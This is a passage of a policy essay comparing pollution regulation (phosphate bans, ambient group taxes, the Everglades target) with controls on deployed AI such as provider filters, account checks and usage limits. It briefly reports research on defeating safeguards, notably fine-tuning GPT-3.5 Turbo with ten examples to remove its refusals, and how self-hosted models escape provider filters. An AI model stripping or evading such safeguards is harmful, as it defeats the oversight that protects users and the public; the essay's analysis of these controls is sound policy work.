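Cohen and Keiser (2017), in *The effectiveness of incomplete and overlapping pollution regulation*, found that the effect of a later round of bans, on phosphate in dishwasher detergent, depended on the rules at treatment plants. A plant with a legal limit on its phosphorus has a reason to remove only as much as the limit requires, so when less phosphorus arrives, it can spend less on removal and discharge almost as much as before. In Minnesota's most polluted waters, where such limits were common, a 1 percent fall in the phosphorus entering the plants reduced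 what came out by only about 0.2 percent. If Minnesota is typical, the bans achieved between 41 and 76 percent of the expected reduction overall and only 20 percent where pollution was worst, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Household Phosphate Bans*. AI deployers could respond in the same way. A firm that pays staff to check its chatbot's answers may drop the checks once the provider advertises better safeguards.

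Some residents of Spokane County, Washington, were probably also avoiding the ban by driving to Coeur d'Alene, in neighbouring Idaho, to stock up on the old detergent, an interviewee told the Spokane Journal of Business. That is one person's guess, but it illustrates why the size of the regulated area matters. By July 2010, 16 states had banned phosphates in dishwasher detergent, and the trade group for most manufacturers accepted a voluntary ban, Time reported. Once the main brands had changed everywhere, shoppers had little reason to drive to Idaho.

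### Filters, accounts and app-store rules

A safeguard built into a hosted model is the AI counterpart of reformulating detergent. Providers train their models to refuse some requests, and many run separate software that checks inputs and outputs. Ansari found that the big suppliers do this very differently. Amazon sells a filter that its customers configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's program has to call separately. Google lets customers set how strictly to block four categories of harm, but does not let them turn off its filters for child abuse material and personal data. A law that required "output filtering" would therefore mean something different at each company. If the café's agent came from a small software firm, that firm might have to set up the filter itself.

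A cloud host can add its own checks and record-keeping to those of the model's maker. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google checks images for suspected child abuse in addition to whatever Anthropic does. For certain powerful models, Google also keeps prompts and replies for 60 days, whatever the model's maker does with its own records. A second company's checks can catch what the first company's checks miss, but the café may not know they exist or be able to change them.

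Providers also control who gets an account. Business customers log in with credentials that let the provider trace each request, and Anthropic sometimes asks for identity documents. Governments could require further checks. Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Such checks would be much easier to apply to a laboratory renting thousands of chips than to millions of small customers who send a few questions a day.

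Usage limits restrict the scale of abuse. Anthropic's lowest tier of business customers can send 50 requests a minute, and a higher tier can send 4,000. Even the lowest limit allows 72,000 requests a day, so it would not affect a café with 100 customers a week, and it would not stop someone from getting one dangerous answer. It would slow down someone sending fake reviews or scam messages by the million, unless they opened many accounts. If a provider catches a customer breaking the rules, it can reduce their limit or suspend or close their account.

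App stores control which apps people can easily find and install. Google's store requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results without leaving the app. Apple requires apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Enforcement is uneven. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in the two stores that make fake nude images, and the companies then removed some of them. The stores also don't control chatbots that customers open in a browser, such as one on a café's website.

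### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, is the most systematic assessment of which of these controls are ready to use. It covers 20 mechanisms that operate while a model is answering requests. Six monitor use, seven verify that records or claims are genuine, and seven restrict what people or models can do. Ansari rated each one using public documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026.

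Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms had a commercial technical basis, meaning that at least one major provider was using the underlying technology. Two more could follow within two or three years, two needed more research and one was speculative. The gaps were mostly in verification. For example, researchers can mathematically prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, but for large models this takes too much computing to be practical. Ansari cautions that "deployable" does not mean a regulator could rely on the mechanism. A provider may count every request for billing without outsiders being able to check the count.

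Ansari then asked whether each of the 20 mechanisms would work against people who wanted to defeat it. The table shows how many were rated adequate against two types of opponent.

| Opponent's resources | A user sending requests | A deployer running the system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A state-level deployer can run a model on its own computers, where a provider's filters and account checks don't apply. Against such a deployer, 17 mechanisms were inadequate and three were partly effective. The first row matters more for diffuse harm, because most scattered deployers are ordinary businesses that aren't trying to evade controls.

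Ansari also considers an attacker who changes the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can undo safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In Ansari's analysis, the attack destroys the refusals that the model learned in training, but other controls can survive. Rules in the software around the model, such as a ban on sending payments, can survive if the attacker doesn't control that software. The provider's filters, usage limits and power to close accounts survive if the provider is still running the model. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a home computer controls all of these and can switch them off.

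These ratings are judgments, not measurements of harm prevented. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, matching five ratings exactly and differing by one step on the other two. This agreement is reasonable for a small sample, but the check did not cover the ratings of how well mechanisms work against opponents, which depend more on judgment.

### A test of how much a control prevents

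Whether a control is ready and whether it is worth having are separate questions. A simple calculation helps with the second. Let s be the share of a harmful use that passes through the intermediary, e the fraction of it that the control stops, and k the fraction of blocked use that does not move elsewhere. Then

net reduction = s × e × k

If 90 percent of a harmful use passes through hosted models, a filter stops 80 percent of that, and 75 percent of the people blocked give up, the result is

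0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54

Out of 1,000 harmful uses, 900 reach the provider's filter, which blocks 720. Of those 720, 180 move to another model and 540 are prevented. The 460 that still happen are the 100 that never passed through the provider, the 180 that the filter missed and the 180 that moved. Raising the filter's block rate from 80 to 95 percent would prevent only about 640 in total. The share prevented is the product of the share of uses that reach the filter, the share of those it blocks and the share of blocked uses that don't move, so it cannot exceed the smallest of the three.

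The last factor depends on what people want. The numbers below are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Type of harm | Passes through | Stopped | Does not move | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A café's agent gives wrong allergy answers by mistake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 72 percent |
| Someone casually tries to make a fake image of a classmate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 54 percent |
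| A skilled criminal writes malicious software | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 percent |

Control at the provider should work best on accidents, which probably make up a large part of diffuse harm. A café doesn't want its model to give customers wrong answers, so it has no reason to look for one that will.

The formula assumes that nobody else becomes less careful. If deployers relaxed their own checks as the treatment plants did, and only 41 to 76 percent of the expected benefit remained, the 54 percent would fall to between 22 and 41 percent. The formula also leaves out the burden on people whose harmless requests the filter blocks.

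### How much use passes through hosted providers

No public count shows what share of all AI use goes through hosted models. The best partial evidence comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which looked at the models researchers used in their papers. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent in 2026, while Qwen, a mostly open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 22 percent. Meta's open-weight Llama models peaked at 12 percent in 2025 and then fell to 8.6 percent, so researchers moved towards particular open models rather than open models in general. Scientists are an unusual group, since many can run models themselves and want a fixed version so that others can repeat their work.

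Cloud companies also host open-weight models and sell access to them, so an intermediary could still filter requests or close accounts. The host did not build the model and may know less about its faults, and it may compete with dozens of others offering the same model with fewer restrictions. It may also be in a country where the regulator has no authority. For a regulator, s should include only the use that passes through companies it can reach.

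Price may reduce that share even if nobody is trying to avoid a filter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. It quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A regulator that made hosted models slower or more expensive would speed up this shift to cheaper models.

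### How good the alternatives are

The share of blocked users who move depends partly on how good the alternative is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, so these two figures do not show open models catching up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covered a longer period, concluded that the gap had narrowed since January 2025.

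Open models' lag behind the leading models seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). People with only a home computer wait longer, but in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

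Even a lagging model can be dangerous. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker banned by a hosted provider could have done the same.

These lags suggest how long a block on hosted models can delay a capable attacker. They are much weaker evidence of how many ordinary people would bother to switch, which nobody seems to have measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, and considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although other copies survive. So k may be high for casual malicious users and low for skilled attackers, even when both could download the same file.

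### Should rules apply to the model or to its use?

Policymakers disagree about how much to rely on controlling AI at the model level. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters argue that action during training and release can reduce the risks of everything people later do with a model. They think this matters more as generative AI spreads, and that some outputs are harmful in any context. Instructions for making a nerve agent would be an example, and a few providers can withhold them far more easily than every laboratory supplier and police force can deal with the consequences.

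Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether an ability is harmful usually depends on context that the model doesn't have. In their example, an attacker finds a company's employees on social media, gathers personal details, writes each person a convincing email and uses the passwords that some of them give away. No step on its own looks malicious. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a rule strict enough to stop thieves would also block honest marketers. They also reject giving the model more information about its users as a remedy, because that would create a new store of personal data to steal.

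Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks happen. Email services can scan for suspicious patterns, browsers can warn about fake websites and companies can train their staff. For biological weapons, they would focus on screening purchases of the necessary materials.

Most of these defences are also controls at intermediaries. A few companies handle much of the world's email, and their spam filters work on a fraudulent message whether a hosted model, a model on a home computer or a person wrote it. Switching to an open-weight model doesn't get the sender past the filter, so that kind of displacement no longer matters in the formula. The disagreement is therefore partly about which intermediaries should apply controls, and the answer could differ by harm.

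Supporters of model-level control mainly reply that many harms never pass through a second intermediary. When a chatbot reassures a father that his child's high fever is nothing to worry about, no spam filter or purchasing check comes between the advice and the child. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards in models have reduced harmful and biased outputs and can hinder casual wrongdoers, but they object to treating these safeguards as the main defence against deliberate misuse.

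Another reply is that better defences take a long time to build. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their approach needs action from many more people than restricting models does, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies would all need protection. They also concede that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. They answer that restricting models would gain only a few months, and that a single discovery that made training cheaper could erase that gain. AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, which is hard to get. A government determined to keep advanced abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones, and could end up deciding which research people may publish.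 They note that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became essential to online banking and shopping.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes that controlling AI systems from outside is enough if the systems have the wrong aims. If that is right, downstream defences that can stop a human fraudster might fail against a far more capable machine. This concerns a future danger more than the everyday harms of café agents and chatbots, but it explains why some people want safeguards in the model, even imperfect ones.

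*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* accepts many of the criticisms of model-level control but argues against leaving everything to users. Carmakers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even if the owner's contract forbids it, and an AI company should likewise expect people to have very long conversations that weaken its safeguards. The essay recommends that each deployer assess the risks of its own use and leave society-wide risks to others. It also notes that small businesses will need shared infrastructure to manage risks at all. Without it, even a well-targeted rule on particular uses would require a café owner to do the work of a safety department.

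Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and GovAI, take a position between the two sides. They doubt that closed models will keep a safe lead over open ones, and they point out that outsiders can make a model more capable by adding tools and software its developer never tested. They would keep the safeguards in the model and add rules for finished systems, the companies that provide them, agents and cloud hosting.

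The sources of the café's mistakes suggest how to divide the work between the provider and the owner. A model that often confuses sesame with poppy seeds will do so in every café, and only the provider can fix that efficiently. The provider can't know when an owner has loaded last year's menu, but a food safety rule that holds the café responsible for its allergy information, whatever software it uses, gives the owner a reason to check. The provider could still make its model tell customers to confirm with staff, which requires no knowledge of the menu.

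### The power to police users

Controls at intermediaries give private companies power over people who have done nothing wrong. A provider can read messages, decide what counts as misuse and close an account that a business depends on. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* cites a warning that AI is heading towards "an era of private governance", in which companies make choices that should be subject to democratic control. It also cites research on corporate standards, which found that firms lack independence, represent few interests beyond their own and tend to fit new duties into routines that already suit them.

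False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for signs of mental distress. If 100 of a provider's million business customers were criminals, a system that wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of the others would flag about 5,000 honest businesses. If the law punished the provider for every criminal it missed but not for wrongly closing an account, closing every flagged account would be the safe choice for the provider. Banks have done much the same under money-laundering rules, shutting out charities and money-transfer firms whose accounts were too expensive to check.

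Supporters of these controls reply that providers already have this power and use it under rules they write themselves. A law could limit this power by requiring companies to give reasons, hear appeals and publish how many accounts they close. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users of online platforms a right to an explanation when a platform suspends them, and it requires larger platforms to have a complaints process. Similar rights would help a café whose provider shut off its AI booking agent.

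Another safeguard is to exempt small users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through its hardware, because governments can find large clusters of chips, measure their computing power and deny people access to them, and very few companies make the chips. Among other measures, the paper discusses having cloud companies report very large training runs. But it warns that such controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. It recommends excluding small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

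That exemption protects the father and the café, but it also covers anyone running a modified model on a home computer. It covers more capable systems each year, as consumer hardware becomes able to run models that match the leading ones of a year earlier. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on computing power can't deal with every small system that poses a major risk, and that governments will need other approaches for those.

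### Reaching people who modify models

A downstream developer often operates between the provider and the café. This company takes an existing model, trains it further or connects it to other software, and sells the result. A booking company might fine-tune an open-weight model on restaurant conversations and rent it to 3,000 cafés. It would also be an intermediary, though much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

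Direct regulation of downstream developers might be premature. Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on the original developers, and add direct rules later if necessary. The original developer could, for instance, supply test results, recommended filters and a warning about the kinds of training that weaken the model's safeguards. This would help a careful booking company, but it would do nothing about one that ignores the instructions.

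Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This spares thousands of small firms from rules meant for large laboratories. But removing a model's safeguards can take only ten training examples, which requires far less computing power than that, so computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

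Testing the modified model would be a better guide. Ansari rates capability evaluations as adequate against people who fine-tune models, because the tests can show how the new model differs from the original. Ansari adds that this is a best case. A dishonest developer could skip the tests or submit a different model. Hardware that certifies which model is running could make such a switch harder. Parts of that technology exist, but none of the four suppliers Ansari studied offered it through its ordinary model service.

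A cloud host that runs the modified model is well placed to test it. It could automatically test every new version on a standard set of dangerous requests before making it available, and compare the refusal rate with the original's. Suppose the original refused 98 percent of 1,000 such requests and the booking company's version refused 60 percent. The host could then ask for repairs or add its own filter, without reading any customer's conversation. A booking company that ran the model on its own computers would avoid the host's test, but it would still have 3,000 paying customers, a business address and a contract with each café.

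## Targets and charges for a whole group of users

A booking company that runs its own copy of a model can avoid every filter that a provider or cloud host might apply. A regulator may still be able to measure the total harm from all such companies, as a water agency can measure the phosphorus in a river without knowing which farms it came from. Economists call a measurement of the total effect in a shared place an ambient measure. A regulator can use it to set a target for the whole group and charge or reward each member according to the group's result.

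### Segerson's formula

The best-known version comes from the economist Kathleen Segerson, who later wrote with John Braden about why runoff is so hard to regulate. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, compared the regulator to an employer who sees what a team produces but not how hard each person works. Each suspected polluter pays

T = t(x − X) + k when x is above X

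T = t(x − X) when x is at or below X

Here x is the measured total for the group, X is the target, t is a charge per tonne and k is a fixed penalty. When the total is below the target, x − X is negative, so the polluter receives money.

Everyone's bill depends on the group's total and not on their own share of it. This still gives each farm the right incentive, because a farm that cuts its pollution by one tonne lowers the total by one tonne and so saves t, whatever its neighbours do. Let C(a) be what it costs a farm to cut a tonnes. The farm will keep cutting until the next tonne costs as much as it saves, so

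C′(a) = t

Society benefits most if the farm keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost as much to cut as it would do in damage. The farm will cut by that amount if the regulator sets the charge t equal to the damage per tonne.

Rain complicates this, because a wet year washes more fertiliser into the river. If farms care only about their average bill, the charge per tonne needs no adjustment, since a farm's own cut saves it the same amount in wet and dry years. The fixed penalty instead gives each farm a reason to reduce the chance of missing the target. Suppose the last tonne a farm should cut costs $100 and lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. The penalty would then have to be $100/0.05 = $2,000. The regulator could also combine a charge of $50 a tonne with a penalty of $1,000, since 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 is also 100.

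Segerson thought the scheme would let farmers choose the cheapest way to cut pollution on their own land, while officials would only have to sample the river. It would also give farmers a reason to avoid spreading fertiliser just before a storm. The main drawback was that the regulator would need a lot of information to set t and k, including the cost of cutting pollution, the damage pollution does and the effect of each farm's actions on the river.

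### Ten farms on one river

Suppose ten farms each put 20 tonnes of a pollutant into a river, and each tonne does $100 of damage. Cutting *a* tonnes costs a farm 5*a*² dollars, so the next tonne costs about 10*a* dollars. Each farm should cut until 10*a* = 100, which means cutting 10 tonnes at a cost of $500. The river would then receive 100 tonnes instead of 200, so the regulator sets the target X at 100 tonnes and the charge t at $100 per tonne, with no fixed penalty.

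If all ten farms cut 10 tonnes each, nobody pays anything. If one farm cuts nothing, it saves $500, but total pollution rises to 110 tonnes and the farm has to pay 10 × $100 = $1,000, so it ends up $500 worse off than if it had cut.

The nine other farms also pay $1,000 each, although each did its part by spending $500 to cut its pollution. They have now spent $1,500 each, while the farm that caused the problem has spent $1,000. The charge creates the right incentive but is unfair to the nine farms.

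The regulator has also collected $10,000 for $1,000 of extra damage. If it collected only the $1,000 and split that charge equally among the farms, the farm that cut nothing would pay $100 and keep the $500 it had saved. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that teams in general have this problem. If the members divide exactly what the team earns or loses, each bears the whole cost of their own effort but gets only part of the benefit. Segerson pointed out that an environmental regulator doesn't need to make the payments match the damage.

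### How the design changes what farms do

The design of the charge matters, particularly if the farms can make agreements with each other. The table applies four designs to the same ten farms.

| Charge on each farm | Each farm's cut if farms act alone | Each farm's cut if they act together |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per tonne above the target, and the same payment to the farm per tonne below it | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
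| $100 per tonne above the target, nothing below it | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| $10 per tonne above the target, nothing below it | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| $1,000 if the total is above the target | 10 tonnes or none | 10 tonnes |

In the first design, the regulator pays each of the ten farms $100 for every tonne that the group's pollution falls below the target, or $1,000 per tonne in total. If the farms agreed to stop polluting completely, each would spend $2,000 and receive $10,000. The regulator would pay $100,000 to prevent $10,000 of damage.

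The second design removes the subsidy, and with it the reason to collude. But rain makes the right charge harder to calculate. If the total is equally likely to be 10 tonnes above the target or 10 below it, there is only a 50% chance that cutting another tonne saves a farm money, so the regulator would have to double the charge to $200.

The third design divides the charge by the number of farms. Farms pay much less when the group misses the target, but the design only works if they cooperate.

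The fixed penalty in the last design can leave every farm doing nothing. If nobody else cuts, no farm can bring 200 tonnes down to 100 by itself, so each might as well pay the $1,000. The farms could also meet the target at a higher cost than necessary. If five of them cut 14 tonnes each and the other five cut 6 each, none would gain by changing, but the total cost would be $5,800 instead of $5,000.

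### What people did in the laboratory

Most of the evidence on these schemes comes from experiments in which volunteers play polluters for money. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) reviews the research since the original proposal and reports that the results mostly agree with the theory. Charges per unit tend to work better than fixed penalties, and some people do less than their share even when the group meets its target.

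Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, tested four policies against no regulation in an experiment where the pollution also harmed the players. A tax on the polluting input and an ambient tax without a subsidy were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly efficient and reliable. The combined ambient tax and subsidy left society worse off than no regulation, and its effects were very unreliable. A policy that works in theory can therefore do harm if players respond to the subsidy differently from what the model assumes.

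For *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) recruited 32 managers from Costa Rica's coffee mills, an industry that pollutes rivers, and 74 students. Participants played in pairs and were not allowed to talk. Each chose to cut between 0 and 3 units of pollution, and society did best if both cut 2. The pair earned a subsidy for every unit they cut but paid a fine if their total was below 4. In one game they shared the fine and the subsidy equally, and in the other a random draw decided which of them paid the fine and got no subsidy.

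If both players cut 2 units under the shared fine, each earned 74 points, worth about $6 to a manager. If one cut only 1 unit, that player's earnings fell by 2 points to 72, while those of the partner who still cut 2 units fell by 42 points to 32.

Each pair played both games for at least five rounds each. The table gives the share of rounds in which both players cut exactly 2 units.

| Players | First game | Both cut 2 units | Second game | Both cut 2 units |
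|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of managers | Shared fine | 25 percent | Random fine | 60 percent |
| 21 pairs of students | Shared fine | 35 percent | Random fine | 47 percent |
| 16 pairs of students | Random fine | 36 percent | Shared fine | 59 percent |

Practice seems to have mattered more than the type of fine, since every group did better in its second game. (One of the paper's formal tests of this is unreliable, because a column of its data adds up to 105 rounds, but the 16 pairs it covers played only 80.) But even experienced players often missed the best outcome. When they did, students usually cut too little, while managers cut too much about as often as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine cut more in later rounds, and about half of the students did. Some participants complained privately that it was unfair to make one firm pay the whole fine when it might have done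 nothing wrong.

The players were in pairs, so each could work out from the result what the other had done, which nobody could do in a group of ten thousand.

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested two ambient taxes. Emissions were close to the best level for society when players could not communicate, but fell considerably below it when they could, because the players worked together to reduce their tax. Such overcutting can happen when the tax starts at too low a threshold. If the ten farms owed $100 for every tonne in the river, with no allowance, each would pay $10,000 a year even after cutting the right amount. By agreeing to stop polluting completely, they could save far more in tax than the extra cuts would cost, even though the last tonnes would cost more to cut than the damage they did. Suter and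 colleagues showed that a regulator who expects players to cooperate can correct for this by scaling down the tax.

A smaller tax then depends on people continuing to talk. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, divided the tax by the number of players and tested it on 192 students in groups of eight. Some groups could exchange written messages for three minutes after every four rounds. In other groups, players had to give up points to talk, either all of them or only those who voted for it.

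| Conditions | Average emissions of the group |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates (theory) | 64 |
| Free discussion | 85 |
| Discussion after a vote, costing 10 points | 90 |
| Compulsory discussion, costing 200 points | 91 |
| Discussion after a vote, costing 200 points | 109 |
| No discussion | 110 |
| Everyone acts alone (theory) | 152 |

Only free discussion reduced emissions by more than chance could easily explain, though each condition had just four to eight groups. Groups voted for discussion once in 16 opportunities when it cost 200 points, and eight times when it cost 10 points. Emissions fell after each discussion and then gradually rose again. Regular meetings are easier to arrange for ten farmers on one river than for a million café owners, who can't realistically meet at all.

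People with experience of the problem may also bring their own beliefs into the experiment. In *Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms*, Suter and Vossler (2014) repeated the test with dairy farmers in upstate New York. The farmers met the target as a group, but those playing large farms tended to pollute more than students in the same role, and those playing small farms polluted less. These differences were related to what the farmers believed about farming's effect on water and knew about their neighbours' pollution.

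None of this makes group charges popular. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* describes an experiment in which people chose between playing under an ambient tax and taking a fixed sum representing their profit under a tax on individual pollution. Some would accept the ambient tax if the individual tax was expensive enough, for instance because they had to pay for inspections. Similarly, a small business facing a full audit every year might accept a group target instead.

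### Group limits in fisheries

Governments have used group penalties most directly in fishing. Hawaii's swordfish fleet has a limit on the number of sea turtles it may catch by accident. In 2006 the fleet reached the limit in March, and the season ended for every boat, including those that had caught no turtles. This is a fixed penalty like Segerson's k, but in the form of lost fishing.

The fishing evidence also suggests that smaller groups do better. Segerson reports that in one North Pacific trawl fishery, dividing the limit among cooperatives gave owners a stronger incentive to control their catch than a single fleet-wide limit did. A fleet-wide limit can also start a race, as each crew tries to catch as much as it can before the fishery closes.

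### The Chesapeake Bay's voluntary approach

The two best-known American attempts to clean up farm runoff over a large area had very different results. The Chesapeake Bay receives water from 64,000 square miles in six states and the District of Columbia. The governments around it have signed a series of agreements since 1983. In 1987 they promised to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching the bay 40 percent by 2000 but fell short. They then set out to restore the bay's water quality by 2010 but missed that goal too.

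The federal government responded with a pollution limit for the whole bay. According to the magazine Choices, the states had until 2025 to cut nitrogen by 26 percent and phosphorus by 24 percent from 2009 levels, with cuts of 36 and 30 percent for farms. But most farms did not need permits for their runoff, so the states had to persuade farmers to change, mostly with advice and subsidies.

They missed the 2025 deadline as well. Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The nonpoint source challenge* that runoff was the main reason. It had been hard to change what farmers did through voluntary programmes, but the researchers also blamed other factors. Nutrients left in the soil and groundwater from earlier decades can take years to reach the bay, governments may have overestimated how well the recommended practices work, and some areas with far more nutrients than their crops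 can use contribute a disproportionate share of the pollution.

A new agreement, signed in December 2025, moves the deadline to 2040. The Congressional Research Service's *Chesapeake Bay Restoration* (2026) estimates that Congress provided more than $5.7 billion for the bay between 2014 and 2024. It also notes that a proposed compact between the states could make some measures compulsory.

### The Everglades' collective target

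The Everglades Agricultural Area in Florida covers about 500,000 acres, most of it planted with sugarcane. Phosphorus from its farms was damaging the Everglades, a wetland to the south, and the federal government sued. The settlement led to a state law, the Everglades Forever Act of 1994, which requires the farms to cut their combined phosphorus by at least 25 percent from its earlier level.

A group target needs a fair starting point, and the amount of phosphorus that farms release changes with each year's rainfall. Without an adjustment for rain, a drop caused by dry weather would be credited to better farming. *Performance and Optimization of Agricultural Best Management Practices* (Sievers, Pescatore and colleagues, 2003) explains how the South Florida Water Management District makes this adjustment. The district uses records from 1978 to 1988 to estimate how much phosphorus the farms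 would have released under the old practices with the current year's rain. In the year to April 2002, the estimate was 227 tons and the farms released 101, a reduction of 55 percent.

Farms must also have permits and follow an approved plan. The district gives points for practices, such as 5 for testing soil before adding fertiliser and 10 for holding back the first inch of rain before pumping water off the fields. Each plan needs at least 25 points, but farmers can choose how to earn them. Results beyond the 25 percent target earned credits against a special tax on farmland.

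Farmers also sample the water that leaves their land, but the district uses these readings to judge compliance only if the whole area misses its target. As long as the area meets the target, nobody has to prove what each farm did. If it misses, the regulator can look for the farms responsible instead of charging everyone, which deals with the unfairness in Segerson's scheme. The farm readings would have been hard to use as the main test because farms pump canal water back onto their fields, so some phosphorus would be counted more than once.

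The farms have met their target by a wide margin. *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades* (Yoder, Roy Chowdhury and Hauck, 2020) reports that they had cut phosphorus by an average of 55 percent and had never missed the target. The reduction was 70 percent in the year to April 2017, according to the South Florida Water Management District's *Everglades Water Quality Program Achieves 70 Percent Phosphorus Reduction* (2017), and 65 percent in the year to April 2026, according to *Everglades Farmers Nearly Triple Phosphorus Reduction Goal*, a report of the district's figures by the Florida Farm Bureau, a farm lobby. Because the group has kept meeting the target, the district's fallback remains untested.

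### What happened inside the group

Yoder and colleagues looked at the individual basins behind the group's average. They examined records from 1994 to 2016 for 166 small drainage basins, each with its own pumps and monitoring. For each basin, they calculated whether phosphorus per hectare and the amount of water pumped out relative to rainfall had gone up or down.

| Trend over 22 years | Basins where it fell | Basins where it rose | No clear trend |
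|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus per hectare, wet season | 80 | 23 | 63 |
| Phosphorus per hectare, dry season | 61 | 3 | 102 |
| Water pumped relative to rain, wet season | 72 | 40 | 54 |
| Water pumped relative to rain, dry season | 56 | 10 | 100 |

So the group succeeded even though phosphorus rose in 23 basins in the wet season, when flooding threatens the crops. Most of these increases were small. A regulator who cares only about the total can accept this, but a community beside one of the 23 basins might not.

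More basins improved overall than improved steadily from year to year. Yoder and colleagues suggest that many farms made one big change, such as waiting longer before they pumped, and then either could not improve further or became less careful. They were already far below the target, so it gave them little reason to continue. A charge or payment for every ton would have rewarded further cuts.

Bao (2022), in *Cost Effective Non-Point Source Pollution Control*, estimated from the farms' behaviour that the required practices cost between 0 and 68 percent more than a well-designed ambient subsidy would have. Nobody has tried such a subsidy, but the estimate suggests that the whole package may not have been efficient, even though the group target succeeded.

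### Why the two regions are not a clean experiment

It would be easy to conclude that collective targets work and voluntary programmes fail. But the two regions differ in many other ways.

| | Chesapeake Bay | Everglades Agricultural Area |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 64,000 square miles | About 780 square miles |
| Farming | Many kinds of crops and livestock | About 80 percent sugarcane |
| Who decides | Tens of thousands of farmers | A few large sugar companies and a growers' cooperative manage most of the land |
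| How water leaves | Streams and groundwater, sometimes after years | Pumps and canals, with readings at each basin |
| Rules for farm runoff | Mostly voluntary | Permits, required practices and a group target |

Sugarcane takes up phosphorus from the soil and tolerates flooding, so farmers can hold water on their fields for longer than a vegetable farmer in Pennsylvania could. The small number of large companies makes it easier to agree on what to do and to notice if someone isn't doing it. The Everglades farms also sit between a lake and state-run canals, so almost all of their water passes a monitoring station.

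Even in the Everglades, no one can separate the group target's effect from those of the permits, the land tax and the threat of further lawsuits, because all of them were introduced together. The best test would compare similar farming areas with and without a group target. But the Everglades shows that farmers can meet a binding target for their total pollution for decades, and that regulators can enforce one without measuring every field.

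### What a group target needs

The Everglades programme has four features that any group target would need. Officials can measure the total pollution without relying on the farmers' word, and almost all of it has to cross a boundary. Officials know who the members are, because each has a permit. A baseline separates the effect of the farmers' efforts from the effect of the weather.

The group also has to be small enough for its members to influence the result. In theory Segerson's charge per tonne works for a group of any size, but in a very large group the payments become impractically large. In the earlier example of a million AI deployments, the weekly number of failures typically differs from the expected 1,000 by about 32, even if the deployments fail independently. Suppose each failure did $1,000 of damage, and every deployer paid $1,000 for each failure above 1,000 and received $1,000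 for each one below. Luck alone would then cost or earn each café about $32,000 in a typical week. With the small correlation in that example, the typical swing would be $1 million.

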